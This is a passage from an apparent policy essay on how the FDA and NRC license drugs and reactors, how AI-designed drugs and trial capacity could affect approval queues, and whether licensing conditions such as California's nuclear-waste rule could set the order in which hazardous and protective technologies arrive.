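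Makary left in May 2026, and on 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since his departure, and new applications had reportedly made no progress. The Department of Health and Human Services disputes the report and says the pilot is continuing. The FDA told BioSpace that career staff were still working on applications that already had vouchers. The nine remaining products may return to ordinary review times, according to *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* in Psychiatric Times.

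A reform that depends on one official's enthusiasm can fade when the official leaves. Mulligan found that the FDA approved 54 generic drugs a month before Scott Gottlieb became commissioner in 2017, 73 a month under him and 61 a month after he left, although a new law and extra fees explain part of the rise. Accelerated approval has lasted much longer because the FDA wrote it into a regulation and Congress later put it into law.

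### What resisted the pressure

These changes left the legal standards for approval in place. Drugs with vouchers had to meet the same requirements for safety and efficacy as other drugs, and the July reactor proposal keeps the old test of "reasonable assurance". But these standards are broadly worded, and in 1956 the same test did not keep regulators from issuing a permit for the reactor near Detroit.

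Courts have supported the drug laws more firmly. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients who wanted to take laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from apricot stones. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that dying patients had no constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first phase of trials. Congress gave many of these patients a legal route to such drugs in 2018, but it did not require companies to supply them, and few have.

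Opponents of a reactor have a harder time getting to court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by Texas to a nuclear waste licence because the state had not been a party to the NRC's proceedings. Anyone who wants a judge to review a reactor licence therefore has to get into the NRC's hearing first, so the new hearing rules also affect who can go to court.

Staff resistance mattered most in the autumn of 2020. FDA reviewers wanted two months of safety data on the Covid-19 vaccines, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance containing this requirement for about two weeks. The FDA then published the requirement in papers for its advisory committee, and the White House gave way. An agency that has just lost its most experienced people would find it much harder to resist such pressure.

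Some of the companies supported the reviewers. In September 2020 nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer and Moderna, publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines worked. They needed millions of healthy people to agree to an injection, and an approval that looked political would have been much less useful to them. Reactor companies have a similar interest in careful review, since the owners of other plants had to pay for new control rooms and training after the accident at Three Mile Island. Scott Nolan, who runs a uranium enrichment company, told E&E News of the need for "a strong, well-functioning regulator". However, a start-up that is about to run out of money may prefer a faster licence even if it is less respected.

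## What happens to these regimes when AI supplies the inventions?

A licence applies to a product, no matter who or what invented it. A drug designed with AI needs the same trials as one that chemists found without it. Singh (2026) notes in *AI in drug discovery* that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover its use in early discovery. But AI could change the number and quality of the products that reach regulators, and it could speed up producing and reading the evidence. Medicines are the best place to look for these effects, because companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people for several years.

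### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Many had reached human trials, though. By one count, in OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), specialist AI companies and their partners had taken 75 molecules into trials by late 2023, and 67 of these were still in trials. The total has presumably grown since. OpenAI is an interested party, because it sells AI tools to life scientists.

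Some early AI drug candidates failed. The British company Exscientia took less than 12 months to produce the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it after Phase I. Another candidate failed in Phase IIa, an early test of whether a drug works. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

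The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. In two pivotal trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts it in mid-March.

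Headlines have called zasocitinib an AI drug, as in World Pharma Today's *ai crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients*, but that label is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, the American company that discovered it, advertises its "AI-enabled chemistry", yet its head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulation. The simulations calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein from the forces between their atoms, a method chemists used long before the current AI boom. Scientists also already knew that TYK2, the protein the drug acts on, was a promising target. Approval would therefore be weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

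Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, will be a better test because the company says AI chose the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. A Phase III trial began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029.

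It isn't yet clear whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of them passed Phase I, well above the industry average. In Phase II, 40% passed, which the analysis treated as no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer Phase II figure of 45% for AI-focused companies, compared with 29% for the industry. Much of the disagreement about Phase II comes from using different industry averages. Both Phase II figures for AI also rest on few drugs, so a few more successes or failures could change them substantially. Ren Feng, chief scientific officer of the AI drug developer Insilico, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, because too few have completed late-stage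 trials.

### Could a trial take one year?

In an essay discussed in McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could fit 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. He also named obstacles, including poor data, slow experiments and human constraints on clinical trials. He was more hopeful about trials in a later interview. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei speculated that trials of better drugs might take one year.

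Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he has confused the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. She points out that a company still has to recruit patients, set up sites, satisfy unclear rules and ship refrigerated vials between states, however good its drug is. The drug's benefits and side effects also take time to appear in patients.

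A drug that works twice as well needs roughly a quarter as many patients to prove it, because the number needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. Companies can also stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. But finding a rare side effect takes just as many patients no matter how well the drug works. Zasocitinib worked so well that a few dozen patients would have been enough to show that it beat a placebo. Takeda nevertheless collected results from nearly 3,000, because it also had to look for side effects, compare the pill with an existing treatment and find out whether the benefit lasted.

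Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way, so testing drugs on them gives companies a good idea of what will work in people. About 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet good predictions haven't been enough to attract much investment, and only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a Phase III trial usually needs 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older drugs have probably put companies off as well, but the example shows that a high success rate doesn't make a trial short.

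Part of the time a trial takes comes from organisation, which AI might improve. Recruiting patients, for example, can take longer than treating them. Each patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the trial will last about three years, presumably in large part because it has to recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma, gave it to the first Phase III patient in January 2026 and expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028.

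A one-year trial is therefore plausible for a disease that responds within weeks, provided patients are easy to find. Covid-19 vaccines took seven months from the first human trial to authorisation. A one-year trial is not plausible for a drug that has to prevent fractures or extend life by several years, unless officials accept a surrogate endpoint. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted in place of fractures. The measurements already existed, but they were scattered among companies, funding was scarce, and the FDA's procedure was long and opaque. AI could analyse such data quickly once someone had persuaded the companies to share it.

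Slow trials also hold back the AI, because models trained mostly on data from cells and animals need results from people to make better predictions, and these arrive only as fast as the trials do. Teslo therefore proposes letting most Phase I trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator, as in Australia. She reports that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, though this figure comes from informal interviews.

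### A thousand candidates

The effect of AI on the queue for approval depends on whether it produces more drugs or better ones. The FDA's rough figures, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, are that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25–30% pass Phase III. If 1,000 candidates start, the number that finish all three phases is:

1,000 × 0.70 × 0.33 × (0.25 to 0.30) = 58 to 69

BIO's averages would leave nearly 90, mainly because its Phase III success rate is about twice as high.

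To see how many volunteers this takes, suppose that each Phase I trial needs 60 people, each Phase II trial 200 and each Phase III trial 1,500. These sizes are invented, but they fit the FDA's descriptions. The table compares today's rates with three changes that AI might bring:

| Scenario | Candidates that start | Reach Phase III | Finish Phase III | People in trials | People per finished drug |
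|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's success rates | 1,000 | 231 | 58–69 | 550,000 | 8,600 |
| Ten times more candidates | 10,000 | 2,310 | 578–693 | 5.5 million | 8,600 |
| Better odds in Phases I and II (85% and 45%) | 1,000 | 383 | 96–115 | 800,000 | 7,600 |
| Twice the odds in Phase III | 1,000 | 231 | 116–139 | 550,000 | 4,300 |

Ten times as many candidates would lead to ten times as many drugs only if ten times as many people joined trials. If trials have room for only 1,000 of 10,000 new candidates each year, the number of finished drugs stays at 58–69 a year and 9,000 candidates are left waiting. After five years the backlog would be 45,000 candidates, which would take 45 years to clear at the old pace. No company would wait that long while its patents ran out, so most of these drugs would never enter a trial, and the FDA's review times would show little sign of the shortage.

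The third row uses success rates like those of the AI-focused companies. Output rises by about two-thirds, but so does the demand for places in Phase III, which needs the most people, so the number of people per finished drug falls by only about 11%. Doubling the Phase III success rate halves that number, because failures at that stage waste the largest trials. AI would save the most trial capacity by identifying drugs that will fail late, but it has the shortest record there.

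Some companies claim they can forecast the results of drug trials by simulating them, in some cases in a month or less. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several high-profile trials in July 2026 and was right about five of the first six. It was wrong about pelacarsen, a heart drug it expected to succeed. However, tossing a coin for each forecast would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. If companies relied on such forecasts to decide which candidates deserve a trial, they would also discard some good drugs, and nobody would find out which ones.

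The number of trial places can grow. OpenAI argues in its paper that the bottleneck is trials, not FDA review. Trials lasted an average of 89.8 months in 2014–18, up from 83.1 in 2008–13, while review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. OpenAI wants the government to pay for more capacity to test drugs. This part of its argument fits the independent evidence, but OpenAI also asks for easier access to medical data and quicker permits for computing facilities, which would benefit it directly.

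### Pressure to accept weaker evidence

A shortage of trial places gives companies a reason to ask for smaller trials, or none. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, worry that the FDA will become a bottleneck, but also that companies will use the speed of discovery to argue for weaker evidence (*AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard, August 2026). The FDA had already moved some way in that direction before many AI-designed drugs arrived, with its one-trial policy and its vouchers for very fast reviews.

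Epstein and Niazi propose that officials state what uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory comparisons can resolve so much of the uncertainty that an efficacy trial may add little. For an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people, only a trial can show whether patients benefit. They would accept a computer model as evidence only after testing it against real patients' outcomes. That is a sensible rule, but Niazi has a professional interest in fewer biosimilar trials, and most AI-designed drugs will fall somewhere between the biosimilar and the Alzheimer's drug.

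Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, expects a political fight over drug approval. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, quotes his forecast that companies will be announcing batches of "computationally validated" drugs towards the end of the decade while the FDA's backlog reaches a record. Ball imagines a Silicon Valley drug company threatening to move to the United Arab Emirates. He thinks the FDA will eventually try to clear the backlog in a way that many people consider reckless.

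Drugs invented by AI would probably strain the hospitals that run trials and the FDA staff who check plans for Phase I before they strain the queue for approval. A drug that has passed only a computer test can't join that queue, because its maker has no trial results to submit.

Tabarrok, a long-standing critic of the FDA, agrees with Ball and adds that AI could find new uses for drugs already on the market, which doctors can prescribe without waiting for the FDA. His example is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors began giving to Covid-19 patients within hours of hearing that RECOVERY, a large randomised trial, had shown it worked. Doctors could act just as quickly on an untested suggestion from an AI, and some of those suggestions would be wrong, as the early hopes for hydroxychloroquine were.

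He also compares medicine to car repair, where a mechanic who has found the fault fixes it without running a trial. But people designed cars and understand them better than they understand the body. The chemist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel prize for computer models of molecules, said at BioShanghai Week in 2026 that "we don't have good computer models for patients", City News Service reports. Until good models exist, average trial results will remain the best guide for most drugs, even though patients differ.

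Foreign regulators could put more effective pressure on the FDA. Tabarrok notes that China has streamlined its approvals and now produces more new drugs than Europe. An AI company could test and sell its drug there first, as Insilico may do with rentosertib. It would still need FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States, and in 2022 the FDA refused sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had taken place only in China. But if Chinese patients visibly benefited from a drug that Americans couldn't get, the old complaint about a drug lag would return.

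### The waits that AI could shorten

Companies say AI has already shortened drug discovery. CNA's *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal* reports that the drug developer Iambic says it can cut the time before human trials from about six years to less than two. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, claims his company has cut it from four and a half years to 9–12 months, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026). But he attributes about two years of the reduction to doing the research in China, which leaves 18–21 months for AI.

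Even a spectacular improvement in discovery would leave most of the wait. ITIF puts laboratory and animal work at five to six years, and BIO puts the time from Phase I to approval at 10.5. If AI made the early work ten times faster, the whole process would still take about 11 years instead of 16. The rest depends on these steps:

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
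| Animal tests | Some tests, by predicting which compounds are toxic | Watching for effects that build up over months |
| Preparing a trial | Design, choice of hospitals, paperwork | Agreements with hospitals, ethics approval |
| Recruitment | Searching records for suitable patients | Finding enough people who agree to take part |
| Treatment and follow-up | Very little without a surrogate endpoint | The course of the disease |
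| FDA review | Checking data, drafting and searching documents | Answers from the company, judgements about risk |
| Reactor licensing | Drafting and searching safety documents | Site studies, hearings, physical tests |
| Reactor construction | Scheduling and some design work | Making parts, pouring concrete, inspecting the work |

Since December 2022, American law has let companies use computer models or tests on cells in place of some animal tests to support a first human trial. Savings in trial administration could be larger. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a claim by Formation Bio, which buys promising drugs and tests them, that AI can save up to 50% of a trial's time. All of that saving comes before patients start taking the drug or after they stop. OpenAI's paper cites a more modest estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phases by over 20%. On BIO's figures,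 that would save nearly two years, which is longer than the average drug spends in review.

Even if AI sped up the licence review, a reactor would still take years to build. Vogtle's owners waited about four years for their licence and about 11 more before the first new reactor entered commercial operation. If AI had cut the review to one year, the reactor would have taken about 12 years instead of 15. Building many small reactors in a factory might shorten construction by more than those three years, but a company would first have to build the factory and prove that the reactors work.

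### AI inside the regulators

The FDA has to judge the AI that companies use in their evidence. Singh describes the agency's 2025 draft guidance as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a particular purpose, including disclosure of how the model works and what data it was trained on. In December 2025 the agency accepted its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. PYMNTS reports that the FDA has received more than 1,500 AI-related submissions and has agreed with its European counterpart on ten principles for AI in drug development.

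The FDA also began using AI in its own reviews in May 2025. In its announcement, the FDA quoted Jinzhong Liu, an official who said that AI let him do in minutes some review tasks that used to take three days. That is one person's experience of particular tasks, so it does not measure the effect on a whole application. Singh mentions reports that the FDA's early tools "hallucinated", producing false information that looked genuine. A reviewer who has to check every reference may lose much of the time the tool saved.

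If the tools eventually halved OpenAI's figure of 9.9 months for a review, patients would get the average drug about five months sooner. That would be valuable, but small compared with trials that last more than seven years. Any recent improvement would also be hard to credit to AI, because the vouchers were shortening some reviews at the same time.

The NRC published a plan for AI in 2023 that covered both the systems its licensees might use and its own work. In July 2025 Microsoft and the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that reactor applicants submit. Because the NRC bills by the hour, applicants' bills should fall if AI saves NRC staff time. Halving the hours for an average combined licence would save about $16 million, which matters to a small developer but is about 0.05% of what Vogtle cost.

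Easier drafting could also slow reviews if applicants submit longer documents. If a company and its regulator rely on similar AI models, both may overlook the same mistake. The NRC is adopting these tools just after losing many experienced staff, who would have been the best people to notice a possible accident that a safety report had left out.

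## Could licensing put AI-invented technologies in a chosen order?

AI may shorten the time between inventions without shortening trials much. If so, which of two products is deployed first will depend more on how long each takes to get approval and less on when each was invented.

### A hazardous product and a protective one

Suppose someone invents a hazardous product in year 0 and needs eight years to get permission to sell it. A second product protects people against the first, and its inventor needs only three years to get permission. These numbers are purely an illustration, and they leave out build-out time:

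| Case | Hazardous product arrives | Protective product arrives | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions ten years apart | 0 + 8 = year 8 | 10 + 3 = year 13 | Hazardous |
| AI cuts the gap to one year | 0 + 8 = year 8 | 1 + 3 = year 4 | Protective |
| AI also makes licensing ten times faster | 0 + 0.8 = year 0.8 | 1 + 0.3 = year 1.3 | Hazardous |

In the first two cases, licensing delays the hazardous product five years longer than the protective one. This extra delay is too short to offset a ten-year gap between the inventions, but it more than offsets a one-year gap. When licensing becomes ten times faster, the extra delay shrinks to six months, which no longer offsets the one-year gap.

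In the second case, companies have four years to distribute the protective product before the hazardous one goes on sale. A vaccine that took longer than that to make and distribute could lose its lead, unless the hazardous product also spread slowly.

If both delays fell to a fifth of their original length, the two products would arrive together after 1.6 years, and any further cut would put the hazardous one first. Companies would struggle to shorten most drug trials that much, but a government can order a review to be done that much faster. President Trump's order allows 18 months for a reactor decision, less than a fifth of the time the Turkey Point review took.

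The example also assumes that the hazardous product takes longer to license, which is far from certain. The delay depends largely on how long the tests take, and preventive products often need the longest trials, as cancer research shows. Some protective drugs can't go through an ordinary trial, because it would be unethical to infect volunteers with a disease like smallpox. The FDA has a special rule for such cases, which it used in 2018 to approve the smallpox drug tecovirimat on evidence that the drug saved infected animals and seemed safe in healthy people. Without such a rule, the protective product could easily take longer to license than the hazardous one.

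### Which technologies need a licence today?

An American company can sell a new product without permission unless a law requires it. The table covers nine technologies that AI might help to invent or improve. Two do not exist yet: molecular manufacturing, which would use tiny machines to build products molecule by molecule, and brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a particular person's brain on a computer.

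| Technology | Who gives permission in the United States | What falls outside the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | FDA | Off-label prescribing, dietary supplements |
| Gene therapies | FDA | People who experiment on themselves |
| Brain implants | FDA, usually as high-risk devices | Headsets that make no medical claims |
| Fission reactors | NRC | Military reactors and Energy Department projects |
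| Fusion machines | NRC or a state government, under rules for radioactive materials | Experiments in federal laboratories |
| Engineered organisms | Agriculture Department, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or FDA, depending on the use | Most work inside laboratories |
| Nanoscale materials | EPA for new chemicals, FDA for medicines | Most nanoscale forms of chemicals already on sale |
| Molecular manufacturing | Nobody | The manufacturing process itself |
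| Brain emulation | Nobody | The emulation itself |

Even where a licence exists, it may not suit a new technology. POWER reports that by May 2026 the NRC had only just proposed the first US rules written for fusion machines. The EPA generally treats a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as the same chemical, so its maker often has to file only a report, even if the particles behave differently in the body.

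A drug made by molecular manufacturing might still need approval, because the requirement applies however a company makes the drug. But no agency could stop the company from switching on the machine that made the drug. Similarly, in brain emulation, the FDA could regulate an implant that recorded a living patient's brain, but it has no obvious authority over a program that ran the copy.

Congress could create new licences, but it would have to start early. In a chapter that builds on the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Writing the rules also takes time. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to create Part 53, and the NRC finished in 2026. If AI produced the hazardous and protective inventions a year apart, and the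 hazardous one needed no licence, new licensing rules that took seven years to write would come too late.

### Regulators judge one product at a time

Even an agency that issues a suitable licence can seldom hold one product back until another exists. The drug law lists the grounds on which the FDA may refuse an application, such as inadequate tests or a lack of evidence that the drug works. Waiting for someone to invent a protective product is not one of them. If none of the listed grounds applies, the FDA must approve the drug.

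In 2010, for example, the FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, although doctors had no specific antidote for patients who bled heavily while taking it. The FDA approved an antidote, idarucizumab, five years later. Delaying dabigatran's approval until then might have prevented some deaths from bleeding, but it would have caused strokes. In RE-LY, the drug's main trial, about 1.1% of patients a year on the higher dose had a stroke or similar clot, compared with 1.7% on the older drug warfarin. For every 100,000 patients who would have taken that dose, a five-year delay would have caused roughly 3,000 extra strokes and clots.

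The FDA sometimes links two products. If doctors need a test to find out which patients a drug will help, the agency normally approves the drug and the test together, as it did in 1998 with the breast cancer drug Herceptin. But in that case the same patient needs both. The FDA has no clear power to hold back a gene therapy that is safe for patients on the grounds that the method of making it could help someone build a dangerous virus.

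Environmental groups have tried to stop the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing reactors until there is a permanent way to dispose of spent fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. The Natural Resources Defense Council asked for this in 1976, and the NRC refused the following year. As the NRC's 2015 *Memorandum and Order* recounts, the agency reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act required it to be sure that a plant could safely store its waste as it was produced, but not that anyone could dispose of the waste permanently. A federal appeals court agreed in 1978, noting that Congress had watched the government license reactors for almost twenty years without a disposal site and had never objected. In 2014 several groups made nearly the same request, and the NRC again refused.

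### California's 1976 condition

California's legislature imposed a condition of this kind in 1976. Nobody may build a new fission plant in the state until its Energy Commission finds that there is a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste and that the federal government has approved it. The law, which LegalFix reproduces as *Section 25524.2*, exempts two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

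The law soon helped to end Sundesert, a nuclear plant that San Diego's electric utility wanted to build in the desert. According to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*, the state Senate voted 21 to 10 in January 1978 to exempt the plant, but an Assembly committee rejected the exemption because of concerns about waste. Opponents had not objected to any particular flaw in the plant.

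California's utilities had once planned far more reactors. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cites a Rand Corporation study of their plans in 1972, which would have put cooling towers every eight miles along the coast by 2000. The law can't explain why all those plants were never built, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975. It probably stopped Sundesert and discouraged later proposals, though there may not have been many.

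In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, to the surprise of many observers. According to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, it did so because it found that the state was acting on economic concerns and so was not intruding on the NRC's exclusive control over nuclear safety. Without a disposal site, the economic argument went, nobody could know what the waste would eventually cost. Tarlock agreed with the result but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on where federal power ends. A state that openly made reactors wait for a safety technology because it feared accidents would probably lose in court.

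According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission has never made the required finding. Diablo Canyon is the state's only operating nuclear plant, and state law currently schedules its two reactors to close by 2029 and 2030. The condition has also discouraged officials from studying nuclear power. The bill's author, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, says it led state energy agencies to leave new reactors out of their 2021 plans for carbon-free electricity.

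Her bill would originally have exempted reactor designs that the NRC had licensed. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that it was changed to call for a study days before its first committee hearing. Opponents had cited the loosening of federal safety rules as a reason to keep the state's condition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker bill in September 2026, along with another that orders a strategic plan for fusion, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026).

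Removing the condition might change little. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped an environmental group negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no California utility or independent power company had shown "the slightest interest" in building more reactors. He blamed the reactors' cost and inflexibility. But a company has little reason to express interest in a plant it can't legally build, so this doesn't prove that none would be interested if the law changed.

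The condition applies only to fission, so California could conceivably get fusion power before it gets another fission reactor. That would change the order in favour of a substitute that produces no spent fuel, but fusion would first have to work commercially, which it doesn't yet.

### The NRC's two-year halt

When the NRC refused the 1976 petition, it added that it would stop licensing reactors if it lost "reasonable confidence" that someone would eventually dispose of the waste safely. A court later told it to examine the question more closely. Its official forecasts then slipped:

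| Year of NRC decision | When a permanent disposal site would be available |
|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 |
| 1990 | By the first quarter of the twenty-first century |
| 2010 | "When necessary" |

In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the 2010 version. It ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not studied what would happen if nobody ever built a site, or properly examined leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep spent fuel. That August the NRC suspended final decisions on new reactors, licence renewals and spent fuel storage renewals, according to its *NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage* (2014).

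The halt lasted until October 2014. By then the NRC had analysed the effects of storing the fuel at reactor sites for 60 years, for another 100 years and indefinitely. It adopted the results as a general rule, so staff no longer had to repeat the analysis for each plant. The NRC renewed the licence of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania in the same week (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*).

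The halt had little effect on which technologies people used. Existing plants could keep running while their renewals were pending, because a plant may operate past the end of its licence if its owner applies for renewal early enough. One reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, did so from 2013. Even WISE International, an anti-nuclear network that condemned the new rule, thought the halt had not delayed any application for a new reactor by much.

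The court had based its ruling on environmental review law, which requires agencies to study a decision's effects but not to wait for a technology. The NRC could therefore end the halt by writing a better study, even though the country was no closer to a disposal site. The same court upheld the rule in 2016, and the rule is still in force.

### When does a condition become a ban?

A condition like California's changes the sum. If product A may not be sold until product B is available, then:

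arrival of A = the later of (invention of A + delay of A) and (arrival of B)

In the first case in the example, the hazardous product would arrive in year 13 instead of year 8. In the second, the condition would change nothing, because the protective product would already be available by year 4. In the third, the hazardous product would arrive in year 1.3 instead of 0.8, a delay of only six months. The condition guarantees that the hazardous product never comes first, and AI shortens the resulting delay by bringing the protective invention forward. But the condition would block the hazardous product permanently if the protective one never arrived.

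The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), which argues for repealing the California law, calls it "a de facto ban". That is a fair description after fifty years, although the legislature set a condition that could in principle be met. Illinois used the same condition for large reactors, at least until 2025.

California's condition lasted partly because the companies it held back could do nothing to satisfy it. Only the federal government may provide permanent disposal. It was supposed to start collecting spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site, but technical, legal and managerial problems stopped the project. Utilities paid the government more than $20 billion in disposal fees and still had nowhere to send their waste. Finland has built a deep repository for its own fuel, but a success abroad would not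 be enough by itself, because California requires federal approval of the technology.

A condition also gives opponents of the hazardous product a reason to obstruct the protective one. Someone who opposes new reactors in California benefits if every proposed waste site fails. Companies have the opposite incentive and will pay for protective research, but only if they are allowed to do the work and can tell when they have met the condition.

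A legislature that wanted a real sequence could therefore set a measurable test, let any company meet it, and make the condition expire after a fixed period unless lawmakers renewed it. An expiry date has a drawback too, because a company might wait for it instead of paying for protection. The NRC's forecasts suggest that officials would also find it hard to choose the right date. The NRC first estimated that a disposal site would be available in about 25 years, and more than 40 years later there still isn't one.

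### The case for sequencing by licence

Sequencing has the advantage of requiring less of a government than a ban does. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. If that is right, a permanent ban on a dangerous technology will eventually fail, whereas licensing only has to delay the technology until protection against it is ready.

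The order in which technologies are invented often depends a lot on chance. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines. Had vaccines come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas after Europeans arrived. But people can sometimes foresee a danger and prepare for it in the right order. For example, cryptographers are now trying to put new encryption into use before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break the old kind, although neither technology requires a licence.

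Protection also tends to work better when it comes first, because engineers can then build it into a product from the start. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks against unauthorised use only in the 1960s. Military units resented the locks and were slow to adopt them properly, and Sandberg cites a claim that some codes were deliberately set to a row of zeros.

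Licences also restrain the people most likely to obey them. Sandberg finds that bans restrain research and commercial development more than the technology itself, because scientists want funding and companies fear lawsuits. Neither concern deters a drug dealer. If a hazard becomes serious only when large companies deploy a product to millions of people, controlling those companies may be enough.

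Officials could also change the order by speeding up the protective product. In the example, taking a year off its licensing delay changes the order as much as adding a year to the hazardous product's delay. Speeding up a product is easier to defend politically, since nobody loses one. But if the inventions came ten years apart, a protective product that needed no licence would still arrive in year 10, two years after the hazardous one.

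### The case against

Licensing delays protective products too. In the second case, the protective product arrives in year 4 instead of year 1, so if a criminal used the hazardous product in year 0 without a licence, people would go unprotected for three extra years. This objection is strongest for products that are cheap to make in secret, because the people most willing to misuse them are the least likely to apply for a licence.

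Officials would also have to predict how two technologies will interact before either is in wide use, and even one technology's effects can be hard to foresee. Hiram Maxim, who invented a machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar waves. Military censors saw nothing sensitive and let him publish his work, which American engineers then used to design a stealth bomber. Some dangers are much easier to foresee. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy, and researchers who make a virus spread more easily can tell that it might escape.

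Opinions about which technologies are protective change. Nielsen notes that in 2002 Bostrom wanted to speed up both surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because he thought they would reduce other risks. Many people now regard them as risks in themselves. Nielsen also points out that geoengineering could protect people from climate change or let one country disrupt another's rainfall. A licensing agency could not easily change its chosen order as often as researchers change their minds, because companies would have spent years preparing for the old one.

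Established companies would have reason to support a licensing condition that delayed a competitor. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. A company threatened by a new technology could argue that the technology should wait for some protective product that was unlikely to appear soon. The maker of the protective product would also have bargaining power, because the new technology's developer could not start selling without that product.

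States tend to exempt their own programmes from licensing, and those may be the most dangerous ones. The NRC doesn't license the Navy's reactors, and an army that wanted an engineered organism as a weapon would not apply to the Agriculture Department for a permit. Governments have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves by treaty. A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. But few governments seem to have wanted such weapons much, and some have developed lasers that dazzle soldiers without permanently blinding them.

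A licence to sell a product comes too late to prevent harm that occurs before the product exists, such as the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory. It also does not prevent deployment in other countries. If ten countries each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a hazardous product, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 65%.

### Where licensing could set the order

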